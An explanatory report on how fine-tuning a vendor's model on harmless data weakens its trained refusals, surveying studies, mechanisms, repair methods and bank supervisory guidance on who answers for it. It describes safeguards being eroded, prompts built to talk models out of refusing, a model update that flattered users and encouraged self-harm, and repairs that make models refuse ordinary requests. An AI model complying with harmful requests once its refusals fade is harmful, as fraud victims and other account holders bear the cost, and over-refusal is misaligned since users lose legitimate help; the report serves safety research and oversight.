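# Who is responsible when fine-tuning weakens a vendor AI model's safeguards

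## What happens when a firm fine-tunes a vendor's model, and why is responsibility unclear?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job. Companies often do this to a model that somebody else built. A bank may want a chatbot that knows its products and answers in the bank's style, and a hospital may want one that drafts medical notes. The extra training can also change the model in ways the customer didn't intend, such as weakening the safeguards its maker put in to stop it from helping with fraud, violence and other harm. If the model then does damage, it isn't obvious which company should have prevented it, which should explain it to the authorities, and which should pay, because both companies shaped the model.

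### How a firm adapts somebody else's model

Fine-tuning starts with a foundation model, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines as a model trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The provider is the company that trains this model and supplies it to others. The fine-tuning firm then trains it further and puts it to use.

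A foundation model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how a provider sets them. In pre-training, the provider runs billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, the provider adjusts the weights again, toward answers that human raters prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to research that Williams and colleagues cite, so nearly every firm that wants a specialised model adapts an existing one.

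Much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from post-training. A bank's fine-tuning works in a similar way, by showing the model examples and adjusting its weights to fit them. Nothing in the procedure separates the weights that produce refusals from those that produce a polite tone. If every example shows a helpful employee answering a question, none trains the model to refuse. This helps explain why fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, though it is probably not the whole explanation.

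The firm's part is fairly simple. It prepares pairs of inputs and desired outputs and submits them for training. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide for cloud customers, sets a minimum of ten examples, suggests starting with 50 good ones and recommends hundreds or thousands for a real project.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The common cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added component called an adapter. For a table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA trains two thin tables, *B* (*d* rows, *r* columns) and *A* (*r* rows, *k* columns), where *r* is small. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *d* and *k* are both 8,192 and *r* is 16, full fine-tuning adjusts about 67 million numbers in that table and LoRA about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. *Low-Rank Adaptation for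 Foundation Models* (2025) describes typical reductions of several orders of magnitude.

Although the original weights stay frozen, a small adapter can change the model's answers a great deal, because the model computes them from the sum of the original weights and the adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* identifies a range of conditions in which adapters perform about as well as full fine-tuning. But whoever runs the model can easily detach the adapter, recover the provider's version exactly, and put the same questions to both versions.

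### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Providers build some safeguards into the model's weights by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards are software and procedures outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring of users, or a human who must approve an action.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes an example of the outer layer. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If a customer organisation repeatedly crosses a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off access. It can also block a single end user without cutting off the rest of the organisation.

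Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the outer layer of safeguards. A request filter blocks the same request whether or not the model behind it would have refused. But a filter only catches what its makers designed it to catch, and OpenAI's blocks on individual users currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. Someone who asks a bank's chatbot how to get past the identity check on another person's account is unlikely to trigger such a block. For harms specific to one industry, the model's trained refusal may be the main safeguard.

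Some safeguards in a model's weights are more fragile than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews evidence that removing a whole scientific field from the training data gives protection that lasts fairly well under later training, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, does not. Removing a field helps guard against biological weapons, but it does much less for a bank concerned about scam letters, because writing a convincing one takes the same knowledge as writing any other letter.

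### Who can see what

How much of this either company can observe depends on where the fine-tuning takes place.

In hosted fine-tuning, the firm uploads its data to the provider's servers and the provider keeps the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how OpenAI tests the model after every job in 13 categories, including advice on illicit acts, instructions for self-harm, and hate. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many examples fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar procedure for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, in which Microsoft screens the training data before fine-tuning and tests the tuned model in simulated conversations afterwards. Customers can't change the thresholds, and the service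 logs only whether the model is deployable.

These checks are useful, but they show less than a customer might suppose. A threshold shows whether the tuned model meets the provider's standard, but not whether it is worse than it was before tuning. If the log records only a pass or fail, nobody can work out the difference from it later. Screening the data for toxic text can also miss risks. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that even ordinary, harmless examples can degrade safety.

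The customer may not know when the test itself changes, either. In a forum thread titled *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had previously produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings, and asked whether something had changed at OpenAI. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again. This is one user's account, but it illustrates how a customer can have the data and the settings and still be unable to explain the result.

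With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and train them further on their own machines. The provider doesn't see the training data, the tuned model or how it is used. Casper and colleagues note that users can easily disable any filter supplied with the weights, and that no central party can monitor use or recall copies. They contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than three million times a month.

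| | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Provider keeps them | Firm has its own copy |
| The firm's training data | Provider can screen it | Only the firm sees it |
| Refusals trained into the model | Fine-tuning can weaken them | Fine-tuning can weaken them |
| Filters and monitoring around the model | Provider can keep running them | Only what the firm installs and leaves on |
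| Safety test after fine-tuning | Provider runs one and reports a verdict or category results | Happens only if the firm runs it |
| Repairs after release | Provider can patch or withdraw the model | Provider can publish a fix; the firm decides whether to adopt it |

The third row is why some researchers think the distinction is overstated. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argued that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risks much closer to those of an open one, because customers can unintentionally damage the safeguards without touching the weights directly. That seems right about trained refusals but is less persuasive about the other rows, which matter a lot for dividing responsibility because they show who could have noticed the damage.

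Williams and colleagues suggest that a firm holding a model's weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one working through a provider's interface. Still, most open-weight releases come without the training data or training code, so the firm can examine the finished model but not how the provider taught it to refuse.

Some arrangements don't fit neatly into either column. Microsoft's list of models for fine-tuning on its servers includes Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Microsoft can see as much of that fine-tuning job as a provider usually can, but Meta, which trained the model's refusals, might not see it at all. Microsoft's description of the safety evaluation names only OpenAI models, so the same test may not apply when a customer fine-tunes Llama.

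OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which will probably move some firms toward open weights, where the provider sees least of what they do. Since July 2, 2026, OpenAI has accepted new jobs only from organisations that had recently been using a tuned model, and from January 6, 2027, it will accept none. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. Microsoft has kept hosted fine-tuning of GPT-4o models open and says it has hundreds of customers for it.

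### An invented example

Suppose a bank takes a vendor's model with 70 billion weights and fine-tunes it on records of 20,000 customer-service conversations, which total 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). The records contain nothing harmful. The bank tests whether the chatbot answers accurately, quickly and politely, finds that it does, and puts it into service.

Suppose the vendor's original model refuses 97% of the prompts in a fixed safety test of 500 harmful prompts, and the bank's version refuses 93%. The bank doesn't know this, because it tested only service quality.

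The drop of four percentage points in the refusal rate more than doubles the number of harmful requests that get through, from 15 of the 500 prompts to 35. How much this matters depends on which 20 prompts the tuned model now answers. Rude jokes would embarrass the bank, but instructions for taking over a pensioner's account would be a serious problem.

The bank's neglect is easy to understand, because firms fine-tune to improve service and so they measure service. *Advancing Fine-Tuning in Azure AI Foundry* (AliciaFrame, 2025), a post on Microsoft's company blog, gives a real parallel. Decagon AI fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini for customer-service agents, and the gains the post reports are in accuracy and response time.

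Banking is a useful starting point because banks have long bought models from vendors, customised them and had to justify the results to supervisors. US bank supervisors published guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026, so there are already terms for discussing a model that one company built and another changed.

### Three meanings of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things in this example, and arguments about lost safeguards often slide from one to another.

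Responsibility can mean a forward-looking duty to prevent the loss of safeguards. The question is then who should have run the 500 prompts on both versions before the chatbot went live. A sensible answer depends heavily on who has the data, the weights and the test.

Responsibility can also mean a duty to answer to a supervisor. If an examiner asks why the bank thought the chatbot was safe to use, someone has to give a reason and provide documents to support it. The bank may have to answer even if no customer has been harmed, and even if the vendor holds the facts the bank needs.

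The bank or the vendor may also be liable to people harmed by the chatbot's answers. Suppose a fraudster gets the bank's chatbot to explain how to pass another customer's identity check, then empties that customer's account. The customer wants the money back, and a court may have to decide whether the bank, the vendor or both must pay.

The answers can differ. The vendor might be the better party to design the safety test, the bank might have to explain to its supervisor why nobody ran it, and the two might share the bill. A contract between them can settle who reimburses whom, but it doesn't by itself excuse the bank before its supervisor or bind the account holder, who never signed it.

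### Why each side can point at the other

The vendor can reasonably argue that it delivered a model that refused 97% of the test prompts, and that the bank then changed it. No vendor can foresee how every customer's data will affect the model, and if the bank downloaded the weights, the vendor had no chance to check. A vendor with documentation like OpenAI's can add that it told customers to run their own evaluations.

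The bank also has a reasonable case. It trained the model on ordinary service records for an ordinary purpose. If the vendor sold fine-tuning as a feature, it did so after researchers had published the finding that harmless data can weaken safeguards, and it knew far more than the bank about how the model's refusals worked. If the vendor hosted the model, it may also have tested the tuned version and judged it "deployable". The bank would be wrong to take that to mean "safe", but the mistake would be understandable.

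Williams and colleagues use the phrase "distributed responsibility" for this situation, in which each side controls different aspects of the model and neither has full information. The phrase describes control accurately, but it doesn't follow that both sides are excused. Each could have filled some of the gaps in its own or the other's knowledge with little effort. The bank could have put 500 prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning without understanding the vendor's safety training, and the vendor could have warned that refusals might weaken, or supplied a test, without foreseeing the bank's data.

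Responsibility is harder to assign when more companies have modified the model. The bank may have started from a copy that a third company had already fine-tuned. Public hubs offer many such models, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations may reuse them without repeating the original safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. In the bank's case, nobody even had a harmful purpose, since the vendor and the bank were both doing normal business.

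Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggested that one reason may be the difficulty of tracing a harm to a particular modification. In the bank example, the original model already complied with 15 of the 500 prompts, and fine-tuning added 20 more. A defrauded customer would have to show that the chatbot's answer was among those 20, which nobody could determine without testing both versions.

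## How much safety does ordinary fine-tuning remove, and can it be restored?

Fine-tuning on harmless data usually makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, but the size of the drop varies widely. In one set of experiments from 2026, some models kept almost all their refusals and one lost more than four-fifths of them. Repair methods can restore much of what was lost, sometimes in seconds. Some also make the model refuse harmless requests, and most need access to the model's weights.

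### Losses from harmless data

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, then gave each model harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. After one pass over Alpaca, the share of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. With Dolly, the share rose somewhat less for both models. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, so careless training doesn't explain the result, although larger weight adjustments at each step generally weakened safety further.

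Both models' safeguards weakened most consistently on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, at least two of which would concern a bank. Qi and colleagues noted in the version they published in 2024 that safeguards can also be removed deliberately, which does more damage.

Any provider or bank that has looked into fine-tuning since then could have known that harmless data might weaken refusals. Newer models and heavier safety training haven't solved the problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful prompts it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Another copy, which they first gave extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, answered none of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 59.6% afterwards. A provider therefore probably can't prevent the loss just by doing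 more of the same safety training.

Those figures come from full fine-tuning with fairly aggressive settings, and they probably overstate what a careful firm would see. The same 100 examples cut the first model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0%, when guessing would get about 25%. A bank would notice a decline that large in its chatbot.

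The results for LoRA adapters are more worrying for a bank. Llama-3.1 still refused harmful prompts after training on 100 examples, but after 5,000 it answered 44.8% of them. Its MMLU score fell only to 65.3%, so a bank that tested only for competence would have seen little wrong. The same training affected Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct much less, raising the share of harmful prompts it answered from 7.3% to 9.1%.

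Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, made the broadest comparison under shared conditions. Their software library, SafeTune, measures and restores lost refusals. They trained adapters on four models, using one pass over harmless data from up to five fields, and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts. Fifteen of the 16 tuned models refused less often than their originals. The table gives the change in percentage points.

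| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions (Dolly) | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

The type of data gives some guidance on how much safety fine-tuning will remove. Maths data removed little from any of the four models, and general instructions removed a lot from all of them. But with computer code the loss ranged from none to nearly total, so a firm could not have predicted it from the data type alone. Seth and colleagues cite an audit of publicly released fine-tuned models that also found uneven results within a single model family.

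*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports smaller losses. Paramkusham trained adapters for three models of 1 to 2.6 billion weights on healthcare, legal and financial data, then gave each model 200 harmful requests. TinyLlama refused none of them even before training. After training, the other two models answered an average of 3.3 percentage points more of the requests. The largest increase was in Gemma-2 2B, which went from answering 1.5% to 11.8% after healthcare training. Ordinary financial data added less than three points for either model.

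It's hard to say why these losses are so much smaller, because the two studies differ in models, data and tests. One plausible reason is that Paramkusham used only direct requests, while some of SafeTune's prompts are written to talk the model out of refusing. The healthcare data did Gemma the most harm even though it consisted almost entirely of short multiple-choice answers, which might seem unlikely to teach a model to help with whatever it is asked. The use of such answers therefore doesn't seem to explain the smaller losses.

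Hosted fine-tuning may be safer than it was in 2023. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets and found that the tuned model was less harmful than the original. They concluded that OpenAI had probably built protections into the service, though they couldn't see what these were. Partway through, OpenAI emailed them a warning that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions. They dropped ten questions and continued. A bank that tests a hosted model's refusals might also be flagged, and would be wise to tell the provider first.

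Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant, a case close to a bank's own business, on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on generally harmful prompts fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop few people would notice. On prompts designed to draw it into unfair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

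They present this as a collapse that general tests missed, and it is a good argument for testing with prompts from the firm's own line of work. However, the original model had hardly refused these prompts either. The percentages fit a test of 24 prompts, which would mean refusals fell from two to none. The original was already unfit to advise on lending. A bank that measured only the change in refusals would blame fine-tuning for a small loss and miss the much bigger problem in the model it bought.

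### How far the scores can be trusted

Fraser and colleagues wanted to study how fine-tuning weakens safeguards, but first had to check whether their measurements were reliable. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, running each job five times with different random seeds, which are arbitrary numbers that fix the chance elements of training. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. After four passes over Dolly, changing only the seed moved the share of requests Llama complied with from 73% to 82%.

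Tuned models also gave more variable results than the originals when the researchers repeated the same test. Given the same racist request twice, a tuned Llama scolded the user the first time and wrote racist abuse the second. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average harmfulness but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

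Every tuned Llama and Mistral model was still substantially more harmful than its original, so it is fairly clear that tuning increased harmfulness, but not by how much. Seth and colleagues ran each experiment once. If random seeds affect their models as much, none of the changes in the maths column can be distinguished from chance, and the "15 of 16" figure is less reliable than it sounds. But the losses of 20 points or more are very unlikely to be noise.

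The scoring method can matter more than the random seed. In the first version of his study, Paramkusham reported that Llama 3.2 1B answered 70% of harmful requests after training on legal text. His software detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed those in the model's output that had curly ones. After he corrected this, the figure was 10.2%.

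The scoring method may also affect SafeTune's results. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench prompts and 22.1% of AdvBench prompts. Seth and colleagues scored HarmBench with a trained classifier and AdvBench by matching a reply's opening words, so part of the gap may come from how the model phrased its refusals. They also describe a tuned clinical assistant that repeated a stock sentence about regulations when someone asked how to take controlled drugs without leaving a record. That reply is neither a refusal nor help, but a crude scorer could easily count it as help.

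This matters for responsibility because a provider and a bank could test the same tuned model in good faith and reach very different conclusions. They can settle little by comparing refusal rates unless they agree on the prompts, settings and scoring.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which could all be partly right.

The simplest explanation concerns the first few tokens of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens with "Here are the steps" usually goes on to give an answer. Earlier work that Paramkusham summarises found that the effect of safety training is often concentrated in these opening tokens. Fine-tuning on helpful answers makes helpful openings more likely, and a small shift in the opening can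 turn a refusal into full compliance.

Guo and colleagues found good evidence that fine-tuning had left two models able to refuse but less likely to start a refusal. They took models that refused less after fine-tuning and, without changing any weights, made every reply begin with a phrase like "I'm sorry". The share of harmful prompts answered fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other.

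It is less clear where in the model this happens. A model passes a prompt through a stack of layers before choosing each token. Guo and colleagues argue that the signal to refuse survives through most of the layers, but that a signal to comply outweighs it near the end. After fine-tuning, refusals became about 11 times more sensitive to small weight changes in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. Copying the last layer's activity from the safe model into the tuned one restored 97% of the preference for refusing.

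The copying experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer's activity determines the next token almost directly. Copying that activity would transfer the refusal no matter where the damage had occurred. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, studied a medical version of Llama-2 and traced most of the weakened refusal signal to changes before its 13th layer. The two groups used different models and both could be right, but nobody has yet settled which layers a repair should target.

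A second explanation is forgetting, in which new training overwrites what earlier training taught. Fraser and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replacing the original answers with the model's own, so it had almost nothing new to learn. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers. This suggests that the damage comes mainly from new content or style rather than from the fine-tuning procedure itself.

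Forgetting probably matters more in large fine-tuning jobs. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 examples, refusals collapsed while most other abilities declined much less. With 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning also sharply reduced general knowledge, as one would expect if the model were forgetting broadly.

The third explanation is that learning a task and losing refusals involve overlapping changes to the weights. If a model has *n* weights, one can treat them as a point in a space of *n* dimensions, which training moves. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes how its researchers found a "danger" direction *V* in this space by comparing a model with a less safe copy of itself. They found a "safety" direction in the same way from a copy with extra safety training. If the weights start at *θ*₀ and reach *θ*ₜ after *t* steps, the distance travelled along *V* is

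(*θ*ₜ − *θ*₀) · *V* / ‖*V*‖.

As Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples, it moved steadily along the danger direction and barely at all along the safety direction. The safety of its replies, as rated by another model, slipped from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement, then fell below 1 after the movement had slowed. Some of the other models tested showed the same two phases. If this pattern is common, a bank can fine-tune a model, find little wrong, and then lose most of the model's refusals in a second round that looks no different from the first.

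### Predicting the damage from the training data

If some fine-tuning examples push a model towards danger more than others, a firm could in principle find them and leave them out. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* proposes a way to find them. For each example, the researchers calculate the small weight change it would cause, measure how far that change points in the danger direction, and subtract how far it points in the safety direction. They add up these differences across the parts of the model to get the example's risk score.

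To check the scores, the researchers used them to rank harmless examples, took five groups of 1,000 ranging from riskiest to safest, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. When Qwen3-8B was trained on examples from the Dolly dataset, the share of harmful prompts it answered fell from 71.3% for the riskiest group to 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% for the successively safer ones. The shares followed the predicted order in 10 of 12 such experiments.

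Guo and colleagues got worse results when they used two older scoring methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples least in conflict with safety. The tuned models still answered more than half of the harmful prompts, and in one case the supposedly safer examples weakened safety more than random ones did. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that the same two methods ranked examples badly in its tests too, so the methods may be the problem. The newer scores haven't been tested the same way, with full fine-tuning on 100 examples.

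Simple rules about which training data harms safety are even less reliable. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most harm, but maths did the least harm of SafeTune's five fields.

Leaving out risky examples can also reduce accuracy, because some of them teach the task. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with medical questions, most of the examples that improved the model's answers also caused unwanted changes in its other behaviour. Choosing data to limit those changes made the medical answers somewhat less accurate. In another experiment with cleaner data, the same method improved task performance with few such changes.

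Calculating the risk scores requires the model's weights and a less safe copy for comparison. A customer using hosted fine-tuning has neither, but it might score its data on an open-weight model instead. Scores from Qwen3-8B carried over to the 32-billion-parameter version, which answered 28.9% of harmful prompts after training on the riskiest group of data and 2.0% after training on the safest. They carried over less well to Llama-3.1, which answered 28% even after training on the safest group. For now, a firm could use such scores to choose its data, but it would still have to test the finished model.

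### What repair achieves and what it costs

SafeTune includes dozens of repair methods, and Seth and colleagues compared three on models they had tuned themselves:

- Task arithmetic works on the finished model. It takes the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and its starting point, multiplies it by a chosen strength, and adds it to the tuned model. This takes seconds and involves no further training once a safety-trained reference model is available.
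- SafeGrad works during fine-tuning. It removes the part of each weight update that conflicts with safety. The firm has to run the whole fine-tuning job again from the original model, which takes hours.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the finished model further, away from a set of harmful content that somebody has to write down first.

| Model and data | Original refusal rate | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
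|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The quick patch did very well where little safety had been lost, but fell short of the original model's safety where the loss was large. The slower methods did better in those cases, though the comparison isn't quite fair because SafeGrad starts from the undamaged model. Other methods that act during training barely beat ordinary fine-tuning when Seth and colleagues tested them across model families.

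A model's safeguards can be repaired without making it worse at its job. After SafeGrad, Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.9 points higher in maths and 10.1 points higher in law than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Another method, SCRUB, reduced the maths score to zero.

Many of the repaired models refuse more than the originals did. That could mean they are safer, or that they now refuse too readily. Seth and colleagues have a test for excessive refusal, made up of harmless prompts that sound alarming, but they don't report its results for the repaired models.

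Repairing a model's safeguards can also make it refuse ordinary requests. Chhabra and colleagues applied several repair methods to publicly available finance, law and medical models, then gave each model 1,000 ordinary instructions. One method raised the refusal rate by an average of 94 percentage points, which left the models effectively unusable. SafeMERGE, which blends the tuned model with a safer one layer by layer, raised it by 15 points.

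In SafeTune's medical example, fine-tuning a clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations cut its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. SafeMERGE, the best of three quick repairs, raised it to 72.0% in 4.3 seconds, with no loss on medical exam questions. If SafeMERGE also had the side effect that Chhabra and colleagues found, the assistant would refuse about one ordinary request in seven, and its exam score wouldn't reflect this.

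Chhabra and colleagues compared their own method, SPECTRA, with rivals, which is a reason for some caution about their results. SPECTRA finds the direction in the original model's internal activity associated with refusal, then strengthens it in the tuned model's weights, mainly for inputs that resemble harmful prompts. With SPECTRA, a finance version of Gemma-2 answered 7.0% of harmful financial prompts, down from 71.8%. False refusals rose by only 1.3 points, but the model also lost five points on a reading test. For a finance version of Llama-2, the share of harmful prompts answered fell only from 8.5% to 7.0%, a difference of two prompts out of 142.

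Repairs need careful adjustment for each model. When Seth and colleagues applied task arithmetic to the clinical assistant at full strength, its refusal rate dropped to 13.5%, far below the rate they were trying to raise, and its medical accuracy fell to 20.7%. The same method worked reasonably well at a fifth of that strength. A firm that applies a repair without retesting could easily make its model worse.

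Retraining on examples of refusals is simpler, but results differ widely. Guo and colleagues brought harmful answers back to zero with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. They don't report whether the models then refused harmless requests too. In 2023, Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data from the start, which worked less well. With 250 safety examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

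In Paramkusham's tests, mixing "safety" text into the training data raised the share of harmful requests answered by 9.6 points on average in the two models that had refused such requests before. In one setting, the share was 2%, 15% and 69.5% in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The text came from a well-known collection of preferred chatbot replies, most of which are helpful answers rather than refusals, so it may well have taught the models to comply. A supervisor therefore learns very little about a model's safeguards from a firm's statement that it "added safety data".

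A repair can also restore a model's general refusals without fixing the problem that matters most to the firm. After two rounds of repair, the credit-risk assistant refused 97.5% of generally harmful prompts, more than the original had, but still gave biased justifications in 83.3% of its answers on lending, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning. These methods are meant to restore the provider's safety training, which had never covered fair lending well. Somebody would have to add that protection, and the bank knows far more about lending rules than the provider does.

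Seth and colleagues argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the loss of safety. Their employer, Lexsi Labs, sells commercial licences for SafeTune, so it stands to gain if firms agree. The argument is sound for open-weight models. In hosted fine-tuning, the firm can measure the loss but can't edit the weights or change how the provider trains the model. It can change its training data, add filters, or ask the provider to make the repair.

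## What do bank supervisors expect of a bank that alters a vendor's model?

Bank supervisors hold a bank answerable for every model it uses, including one it bought and then changed. In 2011 US supervisors began telling banks in some detail how to check a customised vendor model, and they still do so for credit scores and similar models. But their April 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI, so a US bank that fine-tunes a chatbot has to decide largely for itself what to check. British and Canadian supervisors use broader definitions of a model, which cover the chatbot.

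### The 2011 guidance

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look fraudulent. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or misused. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

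SR 11-7 divided validation into three parts. To evaluate conceptual soundness, reviewers examined the model's design and its developers' evidence for it. In ongoing monitoring, the bank checked that the model still worked as customers and markets changed. In outcomes analysis, it compared the model's predictions with what later happened. For a model that predicts loan defaults, reviewers might ask why the formula includes how long applicants have held their jobs, watch for changes in who applies, and compare predicted defaults with actual ones a year later.

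This is harder to do for a chatbot's refusals. Nobody can explain the value of each of a model's 70 billion weights, so a review of the design can't go very deep. Outcomes analysis is harder still, because the bank often can't see what a bad answer led to. It knows when a borrower defaults, but it may never learn that a fraudster used the chatbot's advice to pass an identity check. The bank has to produce the evidence itself by giving the model harmful prompts and counting the refusals.

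SR 11-7 also covered vendor products. The agencies expected a bank to obtain the vendor's test results and its evidence for the design, to validate its own use of the product, and to document and justify any customisation. If the vendor kept its code secret, the agencies still expected the bank to test the model, but the bank could rely more on benchmarking against other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input to see how the output changes.

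The agencies also told banks to plan for when a vendor stops supporting its product. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers now have a reason to do this, because their tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models.

### What SR 26-2 asks for

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the OCC's examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift towards a more flexible approach and lists "streamlined expectations" for validating vendor models among the main differences.

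SR 26-2 keeps the three parts of validation, and validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need can use the model sooner, but it should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use.

How much work a bank does on a model depends on the model's materiality and inherent risk. Materiality combines exposure (how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions) with purpose (what the bank uses the output for). Inherent risk rises with complexity, poor data and the number of assumptions. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

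Under this scheme, a bank could in good faith rate a fine-tuned chatbot immaterial and never check its refusals, even though its inherent risk is about as high as a model's can be. The rating depends on the business the chatbot supports, not on what a stranger could get it to do. The agencies' example of a measure of exposure is the size of a portfolio, and a chatbot that answers questions about cards and fees doesn't have one. It also doesn't help the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks, the two purposes the agencies single out as riskier.

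Other parts of SR 26-2 fit fine-tuning better. The agencies warn that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and they advise further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. They also ask banks to consider risk in aggregate, including the risk that several models depend on the same data or methods. If a bank builds five assistants on one foundation model, a weakness in the vendor's safety training could affect all five.

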